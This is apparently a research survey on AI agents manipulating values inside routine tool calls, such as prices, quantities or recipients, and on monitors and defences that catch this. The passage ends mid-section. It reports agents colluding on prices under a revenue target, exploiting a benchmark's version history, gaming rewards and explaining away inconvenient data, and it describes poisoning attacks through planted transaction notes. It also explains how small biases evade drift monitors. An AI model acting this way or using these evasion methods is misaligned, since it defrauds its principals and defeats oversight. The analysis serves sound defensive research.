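# Manipulation by AI agents through the parameters of routine actions

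## What a tool call contains and where manipulation can hide

Parameter manipulation is misconduct that an AI agent commits through the values it supplies in ordinary actions. The agent places orders, pays invoices or sets prices, as its job requires, but the harm comes from a number or name it enters, such as a price slightly too high, a quantity slightly too large or the wrong recipient. People were doing this long before software could. Traders do it when they spoof a market by placing orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread the market. Multinational companies do it when they move profit across borders through the prices their subsidiaries charge each other.

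An AI agent, in the sense that matters here, is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that takes actions as well as writing text. It works in steps. At each step, as *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, sets out, the model receives its goal, the available tools and a history of its earlier actions and their results, and it produces the next action. Most actions are tool calls, short structured messages that make another program do something. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a call has two parts, a "name" and a set of "arguments". An agent that restocks an office might send this one:

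```
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
    "item": "A4 paper, carton",
    "quantity": 400,
    "unit_price": 25.05
  }
}
```

The name, place_order, is the action type. The supplier, item, quantity and price are parameters. (In machine learning, "parameters" often means a model's weights, but not here.) *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes the same split as a pair (g, θ), where g is the tool and θ its arguments. *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, an entry in FINOS's catalogue of AI risks for the finance industry, also separates the two. It lists one case in which an agent transfers money when it should check a balance, and another in which an agent makes a legitimate payment call that contains an attacker's account number.

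Suppose the going price of the paper is 25.00 dollars. The call above then uses the right tool at the right time to buy something the office needs, but the office overpays by 20 dollars on an order of about 10,000. A monitor that reads only action types gets the same record at either price. Input validation does not help much either, because it can confirm only that the price is a number, perhaps one within a permitted range. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs in this way. It also advises applications to log tool use and to show users the inputs before a call, but a user who sees 25.05 can recognize the overcharge only by knowing the going price.

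Sometimes each value is acceptable but their total is not. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a company where several service agents can each compensate the same customer. No agent exceeds its own approval limit, but the credits add up to more than the company allows for one customer. Detecting this requires checking the running total, which does not appear in any of the calls.

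### Where a bad value comes from

A value in the call may come from an email, a review or a transaction note that an attacker wrote and the agent read. Wang and colleagues call this parameter poisoning. It can work even if the agent has no bad tendencies.

A second origin is training. An agent that learns from reward can settle on a value that increases its reward without anyone asking for it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, using profit as the reward. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep its own price at about the level a monopolist would choose. Any misconduct was entirely in the one number it set each round. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026)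 used a search procedure to train a small neural network that set a fraction to buy and a fraction to sell each day. The procedure rewarded only the final value of the network's portfolio. Over 2,000 simulated days, the network ran 8 to 11 cycles of accumulating stock, pushing up the price by buying and selling at the same time, and then selling out, for an average return of 37.7%.

The simulation allowed that push by letting simultaneous buy and sell orders raise the price. The trained network earned slightly more when the researchers switched this effect off, so the effect was not the source of its profit. Manipulation is also harder to profit from in real markets. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cautions that errors in estimating how prices react to trades can severely undermine such opportunities, so a manipulation can exist without being systematically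 profitable.

The third origin is a choice the agent makes under pressure or for a purpose its owner does not know about. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, LLM agents ran competing firms. The researchers observed no misconduct when the agents' only goal was net income. Then they told two agents running rival roasters to reach 20,000 dollars of revenue in 30 days or lose the job. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra responded by selling each other coffee at about 60 times the market price, using the same listings and offers as any other sale. A hidden purpose can require a much smaller price difference. An agent that favours one supplier only has to keep accepting that supplier's slightly higher quotes.

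Honest error also produces wrong values, and it is common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports incorrect argument values as one of seven recurring types of tool-use error. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) has a category for values that are valid in form but deviate from what the task requires. Honest errors can lean to one side of the right value instead of scattering around it, so a consistent lean is not reliable evidence of manipulation. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless memories of a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task to which the memories were irrelevant. In scenarios refined to provoke the effect, between 38% and 83% of the critical parameters, depending on the model, moved to a worse setting, such as a quick data check instead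 of a thorough one. With neutral memories, the range was 5% to 12%. The errors all leaned the same way even though nobody had attacked the agents or gained from the result.

A lean is therefore a reason to investigate, and whether it is misconduct or error depends on its cause. If the overpayment shifts to a different supplier when that supplier stands to gain, or disappears when a revenue target is removed, the agent's reward or purpose explains it. If it disappears when someone clears the agent's memory, a drift of the kind Dabas and colleagues measured is more likely. The agent's own account is weak evidence of the cause. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts agents under pressure to reach a performance target, gives an example in which an agent explained away inconvenient laboratory values as probable data-entry errors.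 An honest agent that believed the values were errors would have written the same explanation.

### Agents that already set order sizes

AI agents already handle real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of trading agents over about six months. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days in February and March 2026, making about 300,000 transactions worth roughly $20 million. The second fleet traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price with no expiry date, from June to August. It used mostly simulated money, alongside a small real-money book of 5,035 trades.

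In the first fleet, the action type could reveal little, because each time the system woke an agent, the agent had to make exactly one call: buy, sell or observe. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on that fleet, explains that users could not pick individual trades. The model proposed what percentage of the funds to spend, and checks outside the model blocked any trade above a maximum size or outside a set tolerance for price movement. Such a check, made before an action takes effect, is called a gate. It stops extreme values but lets through everything within the limits, so an agent could make every trade somewhat too large without being blocked.

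In the second fleet, the agents also set leverage, the multiple by which borrowed funds enlarge a position. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility at entry. Volatility in the most volatile group was 5.7 times that in the calmest, but median leverage was 5.0 in all six. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, a forced closure after heavy losses, rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. The record contains no sign that the agents were manipulating anything. Leverage followed a risk setting that users chose, and asking agents to work out, before trading, how close they were to liquidation did not change their sizing. Still, the leverage looked steady but was badly chosen, and only a comparison with something outside the agents' own behaviour, here the market's volatility, revealed the problem.

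### Why a detector needs a reference value

The same problem in the paper order takes one line of algebra. Write r for the honest price, b for a constant bias and e for the random scatter of a particular purchase. The price paid is

p = r × (1 + b + e).

A detector that sees only p can learn its average, r × (1 + b), and how much it varies. It cannot separate r from b. An honest agent buying at 25.05 and a biased agent buying at 25.05 when the right price is 25.00 leave the same history, and if the bias was there from the first order, no change ever occurs for an alarm to catch. Once r is available, the detector can compute the relative deviation

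d = (p − r) / r = b + e,

and the average of d over many orders converges on the bias. The quantity r is the reference value: what the parameter would be if honestly chosen. It may be a market quote, a contract price, other suppliers' bids, or the same agent's choice when someone reruns the situation with one thing changed. Dabas and colleagues used a reference of the last kind: they counted a setting as worse only by comparison with what the same model chose when it had no memories at all. The neutral memories then showed how much of the change came from merely having memories.

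Because of scatter, any detector will make mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and its power is the share of bad cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much alone. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random honest one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

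The trading record shows how a respectable AUROC can mislead. Barton and colleagues tried to predict which positions would end in liquidation, which serves here as the "bad case" although it isn't misconduct. A model using 25 concrete features reached an AUROC of 0.822. When allowed to flag 10% of positions, it caught 57 of 205 liquidations, a power of 28%, and also flagged about 580 harmless positions. More than nine in ten flags were false because only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation. Manipulation is presumably rarer than that among most agents, so an even larger share of flags would be false.

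### How much a small bias costs before anyone can see it

In the best case for detecting the office agent's overpayment, the detector has the correct reference price for every order. Honest prices vary around that reference with a standard deviation of 1%, or 25 cents a carton. The agent overpays by 0.2%, or 5 cents a carton.

Over N orders, the average deviation of an honest agent has a standard deviation of 1%/√N. A one-sided test with a false-positive rate of 5% raises an alert when the average exceeds 1.645 times that amount. For a power of 90%, the biased agent's expected average must lie a further 1.282 times that amount above the alert line. Solving for N gives the formula in NIST's *Are the data consistent with the assumed process mean?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency:

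N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1/0.2)² = 8.567 × 25 ≈ 215 orders.

At $10,000 an order, the agent costs the office an extra $20 each time, or about $4,300 by the 215th order. At that point, the alert line is an average overpayment of 0.11%, a little under 3 cents a carton.

The number of orders grows with the square of 1/bias while the loss per order shrinks only in proportion to the bias. A smaller bias therefore costs more in total before the test can find it:

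| Overpayment | Loss per order | Orders needed | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 9 | $900 |
| 0.2% | $20 | 215 | $4,300 |
| 0.1% | $10 | 857 | $8,570 |
| 0.05% | $5 | 3,427 | $17,135 |

A stricter test also costs more. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a company with 1,000 honest agents gets 50 false alerts on average. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces that to one, but detecting the 0.2% bias then takes 478 orders and 9,560 dollars.

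These figures are close to a best case. Hall's *The Statistical Power Of One-Sample Location Hypothesis Tests* states that this kind of test requires independent samples from one distribution with a known variance. The variance requirement is the least concerning, because 215 orders are enough to estimate the variance well. However, an agent that doubled the standard deviation of its prices would quadruple the number of orders needed.

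Independence is harder to achieve because purchases made in the same week share the same shortages and discounts. They therefore carry less information than the same number of independent purchases would. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades opened on the same day as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. If the same factor held for paper purchases, the requirement would rise by a factor of 2.5², to roughly 1,340 orders and a loss of 26,800 dollars. Barton and colleagues also warn against rechecking a test as data arrive. One of their p-values (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect) moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back down to 0.0277. A detector that tests after every order and stops at the first alert will flag far more than 5% of honest agents unless its threshold accounts for the repeated tests.

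The calculation also treats the bias as constant. An agent that overpays by 0.2% on half its orders, chosen at random, has an average bias of 0.1% and belongs in the third row of the table. An agent that behaves well for its first 200 orders dilutes the effect of any later overpayment on its average bias.

The last assumption is that the reference is right, and more data does not correct an error in it. If the reference is 0.2% too high, the agent's overpayment does not show up in the deviations. If it is 0.2% too low, the test has a 90% chance of flagging an honest agent after 215 orders, and is nearly certain to flag one after a thousand.

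## Monitors that look only at which tools are called

An action-type monitor records which tools an agent calls, how often and in what order. It ignores the values inside the calls, so it needs no reference price. Most of these monitors look for drift by comparing the agent's recent mix of actions with its past mix, and raise an alert when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write q(k) for the past share of action type k and p(k) for its recent share. Then

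D(p‖q) = Σ p(k) × log₂(p(k)/q(k)),

where the sum runs over all action types and the result is in bits. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that the office purchasing agent's past calls were 60% stock queries, 30% requests for quotes and 10% purchases. If its latest 200 calls are 50% queries, 30% quotes and 20% purchases, the divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = −0.132 + 0 + 0.200 = 0.068 bits.

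An honest agent's calls also show some divergence, because any 200 calls are only a sample of its behaviour. With three action types, about 0.5% of 200-call windows from an honest agent exceed 0.038 bits, so an alert set at that level would catch the change.

If the mix stays at 60, 30 and 10 but the agent pays 3% more for everything it buys, each ratio p(k)/q(k) is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. At $10,000 an order, the 20 purchases in the window cost the office an extra $6,000. The divergence would also be 0 if the agent overpaid by 30%.

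If each sequence of action types is equally common in honest and biased runs, no test that uses only the types and their order can distinguish the two, whatever its formula. Any such test gives each sequence some probability of being flagged, so it flags honest and biased runs at the same average rate and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Manipulation can sometimes change which tools an agent calls, which helps the monitor detect it. For example, an agent that favours one supplier may stop asking the others for quotes. But the size of the change in the call sequences limits how much the monitor gains. If the agent skips the quote step in 2% of its runs and otherwise calls the same tools as before, the monitor's power on any one run can exceed its false-positive rate by at most two percentage points. Evidence of the change accumulates over many runs, but an agent can avoid the change by requesting quotes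 and ignoring them.

Some drift monitors do read parameters. The stability index in *Agent Drift* (2026) combines a test on how often an agent uses each tool with a KL divergence over the values it supplies to each one. A 3% price rise partway through the agent's history would change the divergence, but so would a 3% rise in the market. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for changes caused by an agent's memory, compares arguments by exact text and pattern matching. The result is a yes or a no, so a price 3% too high counts the same as one 300% too high. Other monitors use information about the arguments but not their values. For example, the behavioural features in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) include the number of arguments per call, which doesn't change with the price.

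### An experiment on tool-call traffic

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much a detector gains from reading the contents of tool calls. The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks in five areas, including calendars, file management and web search, and consisted of 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changed only the inputs to a tool in 7% of the attacks, for example by substituting a file path, only the tool's response in 11%, and both in 82%. A second dataset, ATBench, supplied 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions, most of them two or three calls long.

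Zavrak turned each session into a graph, with one node per call and links between calls that were consecutive or shared data. Each node carried one of two descriptions. The "metadata" version contained the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from their exact text. The content version contained two sentence embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. Each embedding is a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The classifiers learned from labelled examples to separate benign sessions from attacked ones.

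The way Zavrak divided the sessions into training and test sets made a large difference. These are the AUROC scores of one of the graph classifiers on RAS-Eval:

| Description of each call | Test tasks absent from training | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

In a random split, sessions from the same task appear in both the training and test sets. Since different tasks use different tools, a classifier can learn to recognise the task from its tools without learning anything about attacks in general. Keeping all of a task's sessions in the same set prevents this, and the metadata score falls by 26 points. A company that tested an action-type monitor on a random split of its own logs could conclude that it works well, then find it of little use once the agent's tasks change.

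When tasks were kept apart, simpler methods did better than the graph-based ones. Classifiers built from many decision trees reached 0.975 on pooled embeddings without information about how the calls were connected, so most of the signal was in the text. On ATBench, where the sessions were shorter and the attacks subtler, the best content score was only 0.784.

The 0.64 is an imperfect measure of an action-type monitor, because two of the three metadata fields, response length and the argument hash, depend on content. A falsified response may be longer or shorter than a real one. The hash is less useful, because similar values such as 25.05 and 25.06 produce unrelated hashes, but it does show when two sessions contain exactly the same arguments, which may have helped the classifier memorise tasks in the random split. A classifier given only tool names might have scored even lower. The metadata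 score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs, so it may be little better than guessing.

The content score has a different problem because eight models produced the benign sessions, while every attack targeted a single model, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well partly by recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify glm-4-flash among the benign sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, below chance. Zavrak did not run this check on the embeddings, where style is more likely to show, and acknowledges that the detector may have exploited style. Comparing benign and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone would show whether it did, but the dataset contains too few benign ones.

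Even at face value, the 0.89 is little evidence that the detector would catch a slightly inflated price. In 93% of the attacks, someone had altered the tool's response, but an agent can overpay without doing that. The closest match is the attacks that changed only the inputs. In one test run, the detector caught 21 of 57 such sessions (37%), compared with 87% of those where both inputs and responses changed. Those 57 attacks also replaced whole values, such as a file path or a document's identifier, which is a much larger change than adding 75 cents to the price of a carton of paper. On average, the detector falsely flagged roughly 107 of every 1,000 honest sessions.

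Zavrak attributes the low figure to the embeddings, which move so little when one argument changes that the change can fall within normal variation. The problem is worse when the argument is a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details. Their example of a difference that matters is 2% growth versus 20%. An embedding that doesn't clearly separate those two figures is unlikely to register a change from 25.00 to 25.75. Zavrak's detector also cut each text off at 512 characters, so it would have missed a price near the end of a long call.

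A content monitor, which reads the parameters and the responses, can miss an overcharge even when the price is in its input. Extracting the price and comparing it with a reference value is better than checking whether the call resembles earlier calls.

### Two drift monitors proposed for finance

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a system that uses KL divergence to decide whether to block an agent's actions. It monitors the outcomes of the last 300 transactions and the last 200 tool calls separately, so that an agent cannot hide drift in one by manipulating the other. To set each threshold, RiskGate simulates 5,000 windows of honest behaviour from the past mix of outcomes or tool calls and takes the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. It blocks the action if either measure exceeds its threshold, so the chance of a false alarm at any one check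 is at most 1%.

Marín and Chaudhary give an example of an attack that such a monitor misses. An agent has a history of 100 operations, made up of 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. An attacker then uses it to try to send five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under the $5,000 limit above which a second person must approve. After the fourth, the divergence is about 0.002 bits, well below the threshold of 0.085. A separate rule that checks amounts and destinations stops the fifth transfer. It looks for at least three transfers to one recipient that are each below the limit but together exceed it. The third transfer already meets those conditions, but in the example the rule acts only on the fifth, after $19,200 has been sent.

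The example is a calculation with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-positive rates for RiskGate, and leave testing to later work. They acknowledge that amounts, destinations and recipients within one type of tool are "invisible to the current grid". They suggest adding channels for response times, computing costs and error codes, none of which would change if an agent overpaid by 3%.

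Researchers at the bank Santander did run an experiment, though only in simulation. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compared two monitors on a simulated population of agents whose decisions fell into eight categories, one of them prohibited. One monitor tracked the share of prohibited decisions. The other compared the whole mix with an expected mix, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a relative of KL divergence that measures how far each mix lies from their average m:

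JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The researchers ran 200 episodes of 300 steps, sampled 400 decisions at each step, and introduced drift into every other episode. They set both monitors to a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The monitor of the whole mix raised its alert a median of 65 steps before prohibited decisions reached 10% of the total. The other monitor gave 12 steps' warning.

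Much of that advantage came from the design of the episodes with drift. The researchers first changed the mix of permitted categories for 70 steps, and only then let prohibited decisions increase, so a monitor of the permitted categories was bound to react first. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such a monitor can give earlier warning when the mix changes before the violation. When an agent misstates a price, the mix may never change. They note that their indicator "may miss harms that preserve the chosen marginals", meaning harms that leave each category's share unchanged.

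Whoever designs the monitor chooses its categories. In the office example, the designer could split purchases into those above the market quote and those at or below it. If honest prices scatter evenly around the quote with a standard deviation of 1%, each group holds 5% of all calls. An agent that overpays by 3% puts nearly all its purchases in the upper group, which raises the KL divergence from 0 to about 0.10 bits, roughly twice the alert level for four categories and 200 calls. The formula is the same, but the monitor is no longer an action-type monitor because it now depends on a parameter (the price) and a reference value (the market quote).

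It is also coarse. An agent that overpays by 0.2% puts 58% of its purchases in the upper group instead of 50%, a divergence of only 0.002 bits. Detecting a bias of that size took 215 purchases even with the exact deviation of every price, and a window of 200 calls contains about 20.

### Summaries that remove the details

A monitor can also start from the full call and discard the parameter values along the way. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find misbehaviour they have not thought to look for. A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why. The tool converts the summaries to embeddings, places them on a two-dimensional map and highlights regions where actions from one group of agents are much denser than those from the others. A person then clicks on points in those regions to read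 the original calls.

The instructions for the summaries call for generic wording, such as "replace a function argument", and for near-identical summaries of actions that do the same thing in different projects. Purchases at 25.00 and 25.75 would both be summarized as something like "placed an order with a supplier, for restocking the office", and would appear at the same place on the map. A reviewer could still click through to the original price, but nothing on the map would prompt them to. Zhong and colleagues wrote the instructions for coding agents, and a company could rewrite them to keep prices. The summaries would still pass through an embedding model, though, and Deng and colleagues found that such models handle numbers poorly.

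Removing the details helps Hodoscope serve its intended purpose. In one of three tests, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order reached the first confirmed case of misbehaviour after about 3 actions, compared with 31 when the researchers skipped the summaries. Across all three tests, Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling.

It also found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents looked it up. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The cluster stood out because looking through old versions is a distinct kind of action, and this model did it far more often than the others.

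Hodoscope needs that sort of contrast. It works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, and it can miss behavior that occurs in only a few sessions. If all of a company's purchasing agents run on the same model and overpay in the same way, comparing them with each other would not reveal the overpayment, even with the prices left in.

### Where action-type monitors still help

The Commit0 case is typical of the misconduct that action-type monitoring can catch, where the agent takes a different kind of action or takes a familiar one far more often. The mix or order of actions changes when an agent starts exporting files, gets stuck in a loop or buys without requesting any quotes. Marín and Chaudhary rate RiskGate's coverage as high for agents that exhaust computing resources, but that rating, too, comes from analysis rather than a test.

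A monitor that also reads the content of tool calls can still miss manipulation. When Zhong and colleagues showed the model Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's command to list a project's history, it called the command a routine step and recognised the problem only after they described the exploit. Comparing groups of agents did not require knowing about the exploit in advance.

Privacy is another reason to keep these monitors. Tool arguments can contain customer names, account numbers and trading plans, and Zavrak notes that metadata may be all a monitor is allowed to read. A company can still use metadata to check for forbidden tools and missing steps, but a lack of alerts is not evidence that its agents paid fair prices.

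### What the logs of financial agents contain

Checking a price afterwards requires a log that contains both the price and something to compare it with. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed what studies of LLM trading agents record as evidence of the agents' behaviour, and ranked ten kinds of record by how common they are. The agent's stated reasoning and confidence came first, followed by time-stamped inputs and the model's version and configuration. The four rarest were links between an order and the intent or authorisation behind it, human approvals and overrides, external records such as broker statements, and reruns on identical inputs. The ranking is provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries. It also covers only research studies, and trading firms may keep more records.

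The price is easy to recover because trading firms already keep audit trails of what an agent ordered and when, and these would include the price and quantity. The reference value is harder to recover, even with time-stamped inputs. Ren and colleagues found that studies of agents' input data usually control which data were available on a given date but don't record which inputs each decision used. An auditor can look up a listed share's market price at the time of the order, but the agent's log may hold the only copy of a private supplier's quote.

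Because reruns are scarce, an auditor also can't compare an agent's choice with the one the same agent would have made with one thing changed. Reruns are also noisy. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues cite, frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If an agent picks a different supplier when the auditor reruns the order without the supposed incentive, the difference could be chance, and the auditor would need many reruns of each version to tell.

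Record-keeping rules only partly fill the gap. US broker-dealers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered record. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading. According to Ren and colleagues, neither rule makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and memory changes. A firm could keep every order its agent placed but delete the quotes the agent read before choosing the price.

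## Outside text that changes the values in a tool call

An agent that works through someone's email, bank statements or search results reads text that strangers wrote. The language model receives this text in the same input as the user's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it during an ordinary task, hoping that the model will act on it. The attacker usually wants the agent to take an extra action, such as forwarding a file. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence that works inside the model, calls this a tool hijack. Parameter poisoning changes only a value in an action the agent was already going to take.

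Suppose a tenant asks an agent to pay this month's rent. The agent looks up the landlord among the bank's saved payees, reads recent transactions to find the usual amount, and sends the money. One of those transactions is a small payment from a stranger, with a note that gives a different account number for the rent. If the agent uses that number, the stranger gets the rent, even though the agent called the same tools in the same order as in any other month and sent the right amount. The landlord's saved record still holds the correct account number.

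A rule against unfamiliar account numbers would stop this transfer, but it would also stop legitimate ones. If the tenant had asked the agent to pay the bill in the landlord's latest email, the agent would be right to take the account number from that email. Whether an agent may take a value from a source therefore depends on the user's request.

### Checking who may set each value

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called AuthorityFlow, a gate that applies this idea to each parameter. It relies on an auxiliary language model separate from the agent.

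It first splits whatever the tools return into spans, so that all the text in a span has the same origin and the same people could have edited it. A bank transaction, for example, splits into the fields the bank maintains, such as the date and amount, and the note the sender wrote. Each span receives a base authority of high, low or unknown. A claim of official status within a span does not raise its base authority.

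AuthorityFlow then uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to determine which spans may establish which facts. For the rent, the saved payee record may establish the account number and the bank's own transaction fields may establish the usual amount, but the stranger's note may establish neither. AuthorityFlow freezes these permissions before it evaluates any value the agent proposes, so the agent's later justifications can't change them.

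When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow lists the facts each parameter depends on and finds the evidence for each fact. A landlord's account number, for example, depends on who the landlord is and which account the landlord holds. Tracing these facts prevents the agent from justifying a number merely because the same digits appear in a trusted field.

The acceptance rule for a fact f with evidence E is

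V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f),

where S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, A is 1 if every span in the evidence may establish it, and ∧ means that both must hold. A parameter passes if V is 1 for every fact it depends on, and the call goes ahead only if all its task-critical parameters pass. The stranger's note supports the new account number but has no authority over it. The payee record has the authority but contains a different number. The transfer fails the check either way.

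### Results on FactAuthBench

To test the defence, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, a set of 144 paired cases in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each pair runs the same task with and without the attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the agent executes a call containing the value the attacker wanted. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

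The comparison covers several older defences. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting marks that text as data. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and checks for tool calls it still makes, while AttriGuard replays the task to test whether outside text caused a call. IPIGuard and DRIFT plan the tool calls in advance, and DRIFT also constrains their parameters. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading outside text.

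| Defence | Clean tasks completed (Qwen) | Attacked tasks completed (Qwen) | Attack success (Qwen) | Attack success (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 3.47% | 93.06% | 57.64% |
| Sandwiching | 91.67% | 20.83% | 72.22% | 52.08% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 25.69% | 69.44% | 59.72% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 2.78% | 79.17% | 43.06% |
| AttriGuard | 86.11% | 14.58% | 73.61% | 46.53% |
| IPIGuard | 70.83% | 16.67% | 47.92% | 67.36% |
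| DRIFT | 86.11% | 44.44% | 39.58% | 37.50% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 29.17% | 0.69% | 2.08% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% | 5.56% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 84.72% | 58.33% | 9.03% | 5.56% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow cut successful attacks from 134 to 13, but the agent completed 11 fewer clean tasks. MELON did poorly because it looks for calls unrelated to the user's request, and the user had asked for a rent payment.

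Blocking a bad call does not complete the task. With AuthorityFlow alone, the Qwen agent finished 27% of attacked tasks, so an attacker who could not redirect a payment could often still stop it from going through. A repair step, which proposes a corrected value and submits it to the same check, raised the completion rate to 58%.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time. Without source authorization, the check that a source has the right to set the value, attack success on Qwen3.6-27B rose from 9.03% to 62.50%. Without the check that the evidence supports the value, it rose to 28.47%, so most of the security comes from source authorization. When a source's trust level no longer depended on the task, attack success hardly changed, at 7.64%, but the agent completed only 59.72% of clean tasks. An agent with fixed trust levels would reject the account number in the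 landlord's email even when the tenant had asked the agent to use it.

The results also depend on the auxiliary model. With Llama-3.3-70B in that role, 24.31% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.50% of clean tasks. The auxiliary model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Wang and colleagues leave its robustness against more elaborate adversarial reasoning to future work.

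### Why CaMeL is stricter

CaMeL let through only one of the 144 attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, but the agent completed only 63 clean tasks, down from 130 without a defence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. A planning model takes the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts values such as an account number, but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

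The stranger's note therefore cannot add a step to the plan. It can still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts, but the number is tagged with its source, so a policy can block it. The completion rate is probably low because the planner does poorly when the next step depends on data it cannot read, and because strict policies block some legitimate values.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, blame policies that judge a whole call at once. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, so that a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. They tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark that FactAuthBench extends. On the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack while the agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. Part of that difference may come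 from the particular policies tested rather than from judging whole calls, since CaMeL's policies, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, receive the tags of each argument and could draw the same distinction.

PACT also depends on correct labels. When it inferred them automatically for 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time.

In AuthorityFlow, the model that sets the permissions takes the labelled spans as input, which may expose it to the attacker's text. AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), avoids this by showing its planner only the user's request and the list of tools. For each parameter, the planner names the tools whose output is allowed to supply the value. For example, a flight code can come from the flight search but not the hotel search, so a code planted in a hotel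 listing fails the check. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks.

AuthGraph's permissions apply to a tool's whole output, though. In the rent example, the amount is allowed to come from the transaction history, so AuthGraph would probably also accept an amount from the stranger's note, which the same tool returned. AuthorityFlow divides the output into spans, which separates the note from the bank's own fields.

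### Noticing one wrong letter

A company may also use a language model to read an agent's finished record and flag suspicious payments. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a content monitor notices a bad payment as the record grows.

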